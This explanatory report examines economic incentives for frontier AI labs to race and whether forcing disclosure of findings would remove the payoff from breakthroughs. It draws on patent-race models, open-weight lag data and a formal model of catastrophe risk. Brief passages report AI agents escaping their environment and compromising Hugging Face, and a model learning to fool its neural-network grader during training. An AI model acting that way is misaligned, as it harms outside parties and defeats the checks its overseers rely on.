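# Economic incentives to race in AI development, and whether disclosure removes the payoff from fast breakthroughs

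## Why being first pays, and what disclosure could take away

An AI race is a competition between developers to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The main competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others, called frontier labs because they build the most capable models. They compete partly by spending on chips, data centers and staff, and partly by discovery. Occasionally a research team finds a method that produces a better model with the same computing power. If the lab doesn't publish the method, it has an algorithmic secret, and it can sell a better product than its rivals until they find the method too.

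Some researchers think the race would lose much of its force if labs could not keep such secrets. A developer who must hand a discovery to everyone on the day of making it cannot profit from hoarding it, and so has less reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, puts the claim strongly in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026). On its account, algorithmic advantages are the companies' main defense against competitors, and once everybody shares their algorithms, both the defense and the incentive to race for it disappear. (The group's remedy, total research transparency, would make nearly all frontier AI research public at once.)

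Critics respond that shared knowledge could speed everyone up, and that being first could pay very well even without secrets. Economists have studied the same question for other inventions since at least the early 1960s, and their models help show which parts of the claim hold up.

### How an inventor gets the money back

Research costs money long before it earns any. If competitors can copy the result, they can sell the same product without paying for the research, and the price falls until the inventor cannot recover what it spent. Inventors have three common defenses. A patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention for a fixed number of years, which the inventor gets in exchange for publishing it. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects for as long as its owner keeps it secret. A head start is the time during which one developer has an advance that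 its rivals lack, whether or not the law protects it.

*Rent-Seeking and Innovation* recounts a traditional argument for patents, which is that they substitute for trade secrecy. An inventor with a good patent can publish everything and still keep most of the profit. AI labs that were forced to publish, and got no exclusive right in return, would be much worse off than that inventor.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why knowledge is hard to sell. Passing it on costs almost nothing, so any buyer can reproduce it and break the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot tell what information is worth before seeing it, and once they have seen it, they have it for free. Keeping the knowledge in-house avoids both problems, but the owner may not be the firm best able to use it, any productive use tends to reveal it, and employees take it with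 them when they change jobs. AI methods fit this description rather well. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that researchers can often memorize an algorithmic advance.

Patents only partly fix this. Arrow imagined a metal that elaborate tests show can resist high heat. In principle, anyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the discoverer. A second inventor who is prompted by the discovery to test chemically related metals should pay too, as should everyone who profits from what the second inventor finds. No workable patent law could trace all of these benefits. Economists call the untraced ones spillovers, which are benefits that others get from one developer's research without paying for it.

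Arrow's 1962 paper gives reasons to think disclosure could slow invention and reasons to think it could speed it up. Arrow expected private firms to invest too little in research, especially basic research, because they capture too little of its value. If disclosure makes that value harder to capture, firms would invest even less. But he also thought existing knowledge was the main input to further invention, apart from the inventor's own talent, so any restriction on its flow makes later research less efficient.

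### Why a race can draw in too much effort

Firms invest too little in Arrow's model, but in most later models of patent races they invest too much, because several firms compete for one prize.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms competing to make a single discovery. Each firm invests a sum at the start, and a larger sum makes an early finish more likely, though the date is still random. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm weighs its spending against its own chance of winning and ignores the harm to its rivals' chances, so each spends more than would be best for the group. If outsiders are free to enter, too many firms join the race. In this model, having more rivals makes each firm spend less, but the discovery still arrives sooner because more firms are looking.

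Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation* (a reformulation of Loury's model under the same title), reversed that last result about spending by changing one assumption. In their model, firms pay most of the cost as they go and stop paying when one of them wins. More rivals then make each firm spend more, because a crowded race lowers the value of staying in it and so raises the gain from finishing right away. AI labs have both kinds of cost. A data center is largely paid for at the start, while salaries and rented computing power are paid month by month, and Lee and Wilde's version seems to fit that part of the budget better.

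Neither model gives the loser anything, which is a serious gap if the question is about copying. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) adds a prize for the loser. The prize gap, which is the difference between what the winner and the loser get, then drives the race. In the paper's numerical example, two firms compete for a prize worth 0.23 (in arbitrary units). If the loser gets nothing, each firm chooses an effort of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would maximize their joint profit. If the loser can copy immediately and for free, so that both firms end up with 0.23, each firm's effort drops to 0.073, below the joint optimum of 0.129, because each partly waits for the other to pay for the discovery. The expected time to discovery rises from three years to nearly seven.

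So free copying changes the character of the race, much as the AI Futures Project expects, but does not end it. In Doraszelski's example, even when the winner and loser receive the same prize, each firm still puts in more than two fifths of its earlier effort, because each still wants the discovery to be made soon.

"Too much" in these models means too much for the firms' combined profit, not necessarily too much for the public. Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations, in which Mansfield and colleagues estimated a median return of 56% to society and 25% to the firm that did the work. Gilbert's review of research on competition and innovation also reports that society earns more from research than the firms that pay for it. A race that wastes the firms' money may therefore still produce less research than the public would want. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI,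 because we can learn little from ordinary industrial products about a technology whose speed of arrival may itself be a danger.

### What disclosure does to a race

If a rule required every firm to publish its discoveries, the prize gap would shrink, because the loser could use the winner's method, and firms would put in less effort. Firms would also stop duplicating a rival's discoveries, and outsiders could build on the published results, which economists call follow-on innovation. The smaller prize gap would slow progress while the other two effects would speed it up, so the net effect depends on their sizes.

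A toy example makes the sizes easier to see. Two firms compete, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. Gordon Tullock introduced this kind of contest in 1980, and economists have since applied it to lobbying, lawsuits and sport. Patent races share the structure, as *An introduction to contests* points out. Call the loser's payoff L and the prize gap G. A firm that spends x while its rival spends y can expect

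$$L + G\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x.$$

One more unit of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by about G·y/(x+y)² and costs one unit, so the firm stops where that expression equals one. If the two firms are alike, x equals y, and each spends G/4, a quarter of the prize gap. When the loser gets nothing, this is the standard result in *Strategically equivalent contests*. L does not appear in the result, so paying both firms the same extra amount, win or lose, does not change how much they spend.

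Now put in numbers. Under secrecy the gap is 100, so each firm spends 25 and the total is 50. Say that 40% of the total is duplicated work. That leaves 30 units of distinct progress. Disclosure removes the duplication, and what happens next depends on how far the gap falls:

| Rule | Prize gap | Effort per firm | Total effort | Duplicated | Distinct progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 100 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
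| Disclosure, gap falls a lot | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Disclosure, break-even | 60 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Disclosure, gap falls a little | 70 | 17.5 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Progress slows by a third if the prize gap is 40, but speeds up if it is 70, even though both firms are trying less hard than before. In general, disclosure slows progress only if it cuts the prize gap by a larger fraction than the share of effort that secrecy was wasting.

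The figures are invented, and the break-even point depends on the assumptions behind them. Follow-on innovation lowers it: if each unit of effort yields a quarter more progress when researchers can build on each other's results, the gap has to fall below 48 before progress slows. Newcomers lower it too. With four firms instead of two, the same arithmetic gives a total effort of three quarters of the gap, so a gap of only 40 produces 30 units of effort, enough to match the progress two firms made under secrecy. But some apparent duplication is useful. Arrow stressed the value of trying a wide variety of approaches early on, when nobody knows which will work. If only 20% of the effort under secrecy is wasted, the break-even gap rises to 80, so disclosure can slow progress with a much smaller reduction in the gap.

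Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), also reached an ambiguous conclusion, though without calculations. A general rule in favor of openness would cut monopoly profits and might cut research spending, but it would also reduce duplication and let researchers at different organizations learn from each other. He saw no general answer about which effect is larger. He was more confident about a single lab that opens up voluntarily. Progress would probably speed up, because rivals would gain the lab's results without losing any of their own incentive to invest.

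Bostrom lists several reasons why a firm can still profit from research it publishes. Copying takes time and effort, so the originator keeps a head start. Doing original research builds the skill a firm needs to absorb other people's. The best researchers like to publish, which helps an open lab to hire. The originator may also own something that the new idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to reach its own difficult ore deposits. For an AI lab, that asset is most obviously computing power. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computation and data.

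This is probably the weakest point in the AI Futures Project's claim, which depends on algorithms being the labs' *main* advantage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, however, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that computing power drives progress at a high level, and that new algorithms are largely discoveries made on the way to larger scale, which tend to come to those who have the computers. If so, publishing the algorithms would leave much of the prize gap in place, and the lab with the most chips would still expect to win. Both positions are judgments by interested parties, who offer no measurements to support them.

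Disclosure could also affect how cautious labs are, which total effort doesn't measure. Bostrom's larger worry was that openness narrows the gap between competitors. Suppose that making an otherwise finished system safe takes another six months. A lab with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but a lab whose rivals all have its methods would lose the lead to somebody less careful. A disclosure rule could therefore make it harder for any one lab to pause, even if it reduced the reward for each breakthrough.

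### Four things a lab could disclose

The discussion so far concerns disclosure of findings, which means making methods and results known so that others can use them. People also use "disclosure" and "transparency" for practices that keep the methods secret, and the economics of those practices is quite different.

Disclosure of progress means revealing how capable a developer's systems are, but not how it made them. Rivals cannot copy a method from a test score, so most of the prize gap and most of the duplication remain. But rivals do learn that the capability is achievable and how far behind they are. That could lead them to give up or to push harder. The simple contest above cannot show which, because its firms choose their effort once, without seeing their rivals' progress.

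Disclosure of safety practices covers how a lab tests, restrains and monitors its models. Bostrom judged the long-term effects of openness by two standards, the benefit to people now alive and the total well-being of future generations, and thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good by both. He warned that openness about source code or science could tighten the race. A lab seems to give away little commercial advantage by disclosing its safety practices. But Pachocki observes that concrete advances in alignment (getting an AI to do the right thing by human standards) have usually been intertwined with general AI progress. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that was also key to the early AI assistants. A lab that had published it purely as safety work would have given competitors an important ingredient of a product.

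Model access means letting outsiders use a model without giving them the methods behind it or its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Labs already sell access, which is how they profit from being first. Outsiders can invent things with the model, so access brings some follow-on innovation while the owner keeps the main advantage. Some knowledge still leaks out, because a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. When OpenAI released its early reasoning model o1-preview, it hid the model's written chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to keep that reasoning useful for safety monitoring, and a secondary reason was to prevent distillation.

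### The pressure as people in the labs describe it

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with AI models developing their own successors. The signatories warned that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace, but did not ask anyone to publish their methods.

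Pachocki's essay, dated September 6, shows the same pressure shaping one company's research plan. He wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improving AI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also wrote that he did not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research. In his view, no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In this account, the payoff is more a place at the frontier than the profit from any particular method, so a rule about publishing methods would affect only part of it.

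The same week, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that executives and researchers said they could not safely slow the race on their own. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Despite this pressure, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a general pause, saying that China would not join one and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

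## How AI companies turned to secrecy, and how long a secret lead lasts

A disclosure rule can take away much of the profit from a breakthrough only if much of that profit comes from keeping it secret. In the 2010s it probably didn't, because the leading AI labs published most of their best ideas. In 2017 Google's *Attention Is All You Need* described the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current chatbots, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020, when it published the size of GPT-3 (175 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training) and the mix of text it had used for training, but not the weights themselves.

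OpenAI became more secretive with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it described what the model could do and where it failed, but withheld the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. The main design detail it disclosed was that GPT-4 was a transformer, a type of model developed at Google.

Google later became more guarded too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's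 *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the same report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The testimony is anonymous, but the motive is plausible because investors had worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta then appeared to back away from them. Several Chinese labs moved toward open models in 2025. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes how Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited the success of its competitor DeepSeek. These companies mostly released model weights, which don't reveal how to build the next model. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training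 data that the standard definition of open source requires.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their data, their models and the models' effects. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41, down from 58 a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM led with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35, DeepSeek at 32 and Meta at 31. Meta had scored 60 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

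Part of the drop occurred because the researchers made several of the index's questions harder. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Google, OpenAI and four others earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that five of the largest American developers landed in the middle of the table, and suggests that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a good one.

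The index is not a good measure of algorithmic secrets in particular. DeepSeek scored only 32 in the year it published a detailed recipe for a type of model that OpenAI had built in secret.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI announced that model, o1, on September 12, 2024, and released an early version called o1-preview the same day. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason better, rewarding good outputs so that the model produces more of them. On the AIME, a contest for strong American high school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model.

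OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) did not explain how the training algorithm worked, how it assigned rewards or what problems it used. It also gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the raw chains of thought. But it did show rivals that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at large scale, and its graphs showed accuracy still rising with more training and more time to think. This was useful guidance for any lab deciding how to use its computing power.

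DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts it 130 days behind. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, slightly more than o1, but it answered 71.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with 77.3% for o1.

DeepSeek published the weights and much of the method. The algorithm at the center of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question 16 times, and a simple program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the code if the task was to write some. GRPO then compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers in its group:

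$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the model gets 4 of the 16 right. The mean score is 0.25, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the question adds nothing to training. An older algorithm needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how promising an answer is. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

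This and a reward for correct formatting were nearly all it took to raise an experimental version, called R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME during training. DeepSeek disclosed the learning rate, the number of training steps and the later stages that made R1's answers more readable. It also described an approach that failed. When a neural network did the grading instead of a simple program, the model tended to learn how to fool the network. Reading about this failure could save a competitor a good deal of experimenting. DeepSeek did not release its training data.

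It is less clear how DeepSeek caught up so quickly. It had published GRPO in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, so at least part of the method was its own. It may also have been helped by answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many of these, but says it did not include them on purpose. Those pages are unlikely to have contained much of o1's reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden. Several labs, not just DeepSeek, released reasoning models within months of o1, and some used much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

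### The lag in late 2026

R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download it. Several groups now track the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The lag was long in 2023. By the composite score in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released early that year, until July 2024.

Raschka finds much shorter lags since then. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

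Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a somewhat shorter lag for slightly older models, though it had measured a longer one through most of 2025. The table also includes two general estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one that Mozilla derived from the length of the tasks models can complete.

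| Estimate | Date | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months (best overall), 6 months (best American) |

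Public tests may make followers look closer to the leader than they are, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks written after R1's release, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions were private. However, the leader's head start over its nearest competitor may be shorter than the open-weight lag, because another closed lab may match the leader before any open one does. All of these figures count from when a model goes on sale, although the lab may have had it for some time before that.

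Secrets have leaked quickly in other industries too. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms. Rivals usually knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. The AI lags look shorter, and the comparison probably understates the difference. Mansfield measured only how long information took to reach a rival, while the open-weight lag also includes the time the rival needs to build and release a competing model.

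Because of that extra time, the effect of a disclosure rule depends on when a lab has to publish. Epoch AI suggests that a training run typically takes three months. Suppose a lab discovers a method, spends three months training a model with it, and releases the model, and a rival matches it four months later. The rival spent three of those four months on its own training run, so keeping the method secret after release gained the lab only one month. If the lab had to publish on release day, its lead would shrink from four months to three. If it had to publish on the day of the discovery, the rival could start training at the same time and, with enough chips, finish at the same time.

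Real rivals keep working before they hear of a discovery, so the gain from secrecy could be smaller or its timing less predictable. But a disclosure rule that took effect only when a product came out would probably leave most of a lead like this one in place.

### How the knowledge gets out

The firms Mansfield studied lost their secrets through employees who changed jobs, conversations between engineers at different companies, and suppliers and customers. Rivals also read their patent applications and took their products apart. Most of these channels have close equivalents in AI.

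Staff moves are the hardest to stop, though Google DeepMind has tried. Heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* cites former employees who say that some of DeepMind's UK staff are barred from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, and that the company pays them throughout. Two former employees described six months as common, which is also the length of DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers and close to the time that rivals take to catch up. DeepMind must think that keeping these people away from rivals is worth the money, though it may be worried about losing their talent as much as its secrets.

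Employees still leave AI companies. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes a post that former Google employee Peter J. Liu wrote when the company reshuffled its AI leadership in August 2026. He wrote that "The Gemini leadership left", referring to Google's main family of models, and predicted more departures. Such moves don't always help the smaller labs. Epoch AI observes that researchers move from labs with a lot of computing power to labs with less, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but also move the other way, often for more money.

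Published work is a second channel, and can be useful even when incomplete. Using limited public information, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success showed others that it was possible and made them try harder. Disclosing progress can therefore speed up the search for the method, as OpenAI's o1 announcement probably did.

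Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that passing on R1's reasoning ability to another model takes only about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, not far below R1 itself, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A lab can distill a model without knowing how it was built, so distillation erodes a lead even if the methods behind it stay secret. The leading lab's main defense is to stop selling access to its best model, but it would then lose the revenue.

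Finally, two labs may find the same thing independently. DeepSeek's early work on GRPO suggests that independent discovery played some part in R1, but nobody outside the company can say how large a part it or the other channels played. Copying doesn't explain all of the progress. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and another Chinese lab, Zhipu, still use more computing power on experiments than on training their final models. They would have little reason to do so if they could get everything they needed from rivals.

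### What else protects a lead

Companies in other industries protect their innovations in several ways at once. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a survey of 1,478 research labs at American manufacturers. Each lab estimated the share of its innovations for which each method of protection had been effective. For new products, the average was 53% for a head start, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. For new production processes, it was 51% for secrecy, 38% for a head start and 23% for patents.

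An AI training method is more like a process than a product, because customers buy the finished model and never see how the lab made it. So secrecy may be worth more to an AI lab than to a typical manufacturer. But the manufacturers also put considerable weight on their factories, with an average of 46% for products and 43% for processes. A rival that learns a method still needs the facilities to use it.

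Computing power is the closest thing AI labs have to a factory. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI examined how labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might catch up, and concluded that they probably could not. Better ideas don't reliably favor the smaller lab, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Small labs can copy big ones, but big labs also read the small labs' papers. Epoch AI thought distillation was the most promising route, but guessed that it could make up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage.

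Some methods also bring larger gains to companies with more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed, and could explain less than a factor of 10. Other improvements in the literature seemed to add less than another factor of 10. They then compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at increasing scales, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Including this effect, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

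A little arithmetic shows how an advantage can grow this way. Suppose that the old design needs C units of computing power to reach some level of performance, and the new one needs only C to the power of 0.9. The new design then saves a factor of

$$\frac{C}{C^{0.9}} = C^{0.1}.$$

With this invented exponent, the saving is tenfold when C is 10¹⁰ and a hundredfold when C is 10²⁰. If a lab publishes a method like this, everyone can use it, but the labs with the most chips gain the most. Disclosure would then narrow the prize gap less than one might expect, and could sometimes widen it.

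The same study also makes it harder to attribute past leads to secrecy, because its largest single gain came from an idea that Google published. The study is less informative about the present, because Gundlach and colleagues could only test public methods and the period they studied ends in 2023, just as OpenAI stopped describing its models.

Data and customers also protect a lead. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data licensed from other companies, which a rival cannot get by reading a paper. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, raises the possibility that closed labs will train directly on feedback from their users. A lab with more users would then get better models, which would bring in more users.

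Many of the remaining secrets may also be too small and too numerous to leak all at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and their speed depends mostly on tools and resources. If that is right, a lab usually has thousands of minor fixes to keep secret rather than one great discovery. Those fixes may be harder to pass on in conversation than a single idea, and harder to write up under a disclosure rule. Anthropic has a stake in the question, but its account fits Pachocki's view that computing power drives most progress.

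### What a short lead earns

As of April 2026, the labs' leads had not made them profitable, which Epoch AI attributed mainly to research costs. A rival that copies a finding avoids much of the cost of researching it, so it can charge less.

Open models limit how much the leaders can charge. By Mozilla's comparison, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability and cost 60% as much. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter is a skewed sample, though, since most people who use Claude don't go through it. Axios also noted that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model.

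Many customers still pay extra for the best model. Interconnects argues that this is because each new closed model can do some valuable task that no earlier model could, and by the time open models catch up, the closed labs have moved on to the next task. A four-month lead can therefore be worth a lot, as long as the lab keeps gaining new ones.

None of this establishes how much of the leading labs' revenue comes from secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have secret methods, but they also have more chips than most of their competitors, established products and many paying users. Labs that publish their methods and weights, such as DeepSeek, have far less computing power and charge lower prices, so secrecy is only one of several things that could explain a difference in revenue. Because the lags are short, any one secret is unlikely to earn a large profit for years. A steady supply of new secrets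 might still account for a substantial part of the leaders' income. To remove that income, a disclosure rule would have to make labs disclose each discovery before they turned it into a product.

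## A model in which publishing every finding ends the race

The strictest version of such a rule would make every lab publish each finding the same day. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how profit-seeking labs would respond and concluded that they would choose to slow to the pace they would pick if they could decide together. In the simple contest described earlier, disclosure could either slow progress or speed it up, but that contest did not include the possibility of catastrophe, and a lab could still win by trying harder after disclosure.

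### What the labs choose

The model covers a takeoff period, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The period starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and they keep that share for the whole period. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

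Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and better models speed up research. A lab that spends 50% on research finishes in 18 months. Spending 25% instead delays the finish by only about four months, partly because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, or a comparable failure, and it destroys every lab's stake regardless of which lab caused it. Some of the danger comes from using a capable model and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A delay therefore prolongs exposure to each dangerous model but allows more safety research before the next one. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of that research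 outweighs the danger from the longer exposure.

The monthly dangers add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives 75%. The important quantity is V, the "value of a month", which is how much H falls if the labs take one month longer. At the racing pace, V is 0.083.

If no catastrophe occurs, each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B, which is the entire prize gap between the winner and the others. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A one-year lead over two level rivals raises that chance from a third to 55%.

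### When a lab stops speeding up

If a lab level with its rivals could finish a month sooner, it would get its money a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r, or 0.25%. Its chance of winning would also rise from 33.3% to 35%. Since the prize is worth 3B and the lab expects 2B in total, this higher chance would raise its expected payoff by 2.5%.

The gain from better odds is κ(N−1)π/N, where N is the number of labs. The contest sensitivity κ, 0.075 here, measures how strongly a month's head start affects the odds. The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, π, is one half.

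The cost of going faster is extra danger. But each lab's research produces only one Nth of the industry's danger, so a month's speed-up costs V/N. The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

$$\frac{V}{N} = r + \frac{\kappa (N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad\text{or}\quad V = Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi.$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is the racing lab's hurdle, the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which it will accept another month of delay. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3%, made up of 0.25% from the discount rate, 0.50% from the hazard externality (the danger to others, which the lab ignores) and 7.5% from the contest.

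If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all finish together. No lab improves its odds, and the industry takes all of the danger into account, so the condition is V = r. The industry would accept a month of delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.25%, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab would require.

| Arrangement | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff, months | Catastrophe |
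|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize goes to a random lab | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | – | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is nearly a ban at first. But if computing power doubles every six months, the labs have about 2,900 times as much after 69 months, and 0.06% of that is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start.

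The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the model's two forces can be removed. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. The table removes the contest first, by making the prize random, and the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which makes the contest seem responsible for nearly all of the difference. If each lab instead counted the full danger of its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%.

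### Why publication removes both forces

Suppose that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All three then work from the same stock of knowledge and finish on the same day. A lab that does more research brings its rivals' finish forward exactly as much as its own, so its chance of winning stays at one third and the contest term disappears. The prize is still worth 3B, but the prize gap no longer rewards speed. The gap stays the same size, whereas it shrinks when a loser copies the winner.

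The hazard externality disappears for a less obvious reason. In the secret race, a lab that does more research moves its own finishing date by the full amount while adding only a third as much to the industry's danger as if all three had done the same. Under publication, its research is one third of a shared effort, so it moves the shared date by only a third as much too. If τ is the number of months saved when all the labs do a little more research, one lab's extra research saves τ/N months and adds Vτ/N to the hazard. It stops when

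$$\frac{V\tau}{N} = \frac{r\tau}{N}.$$

The τ and the N cancel, leaving V = r, the condition under the common rule. The labs still decide separately, but they end up at 69 months and a 6% risk.

Gan defines the shared effort as the average of the three research shares, so three labs that pool their work go no faster than one lab working alone. This is odd, because a main argument against disclosure is that it speeds up research by ending duplication. But the assumption matters less than it seems to. If the three efforts were added together instead, each lab's research would have three times the effect on both the finishing date and the danger. The ratio of the two effects would be the same, and each lab would do a third as much research. Pooling would speed up the takeoff only if the labs failed to cut back.

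### What the result depends on

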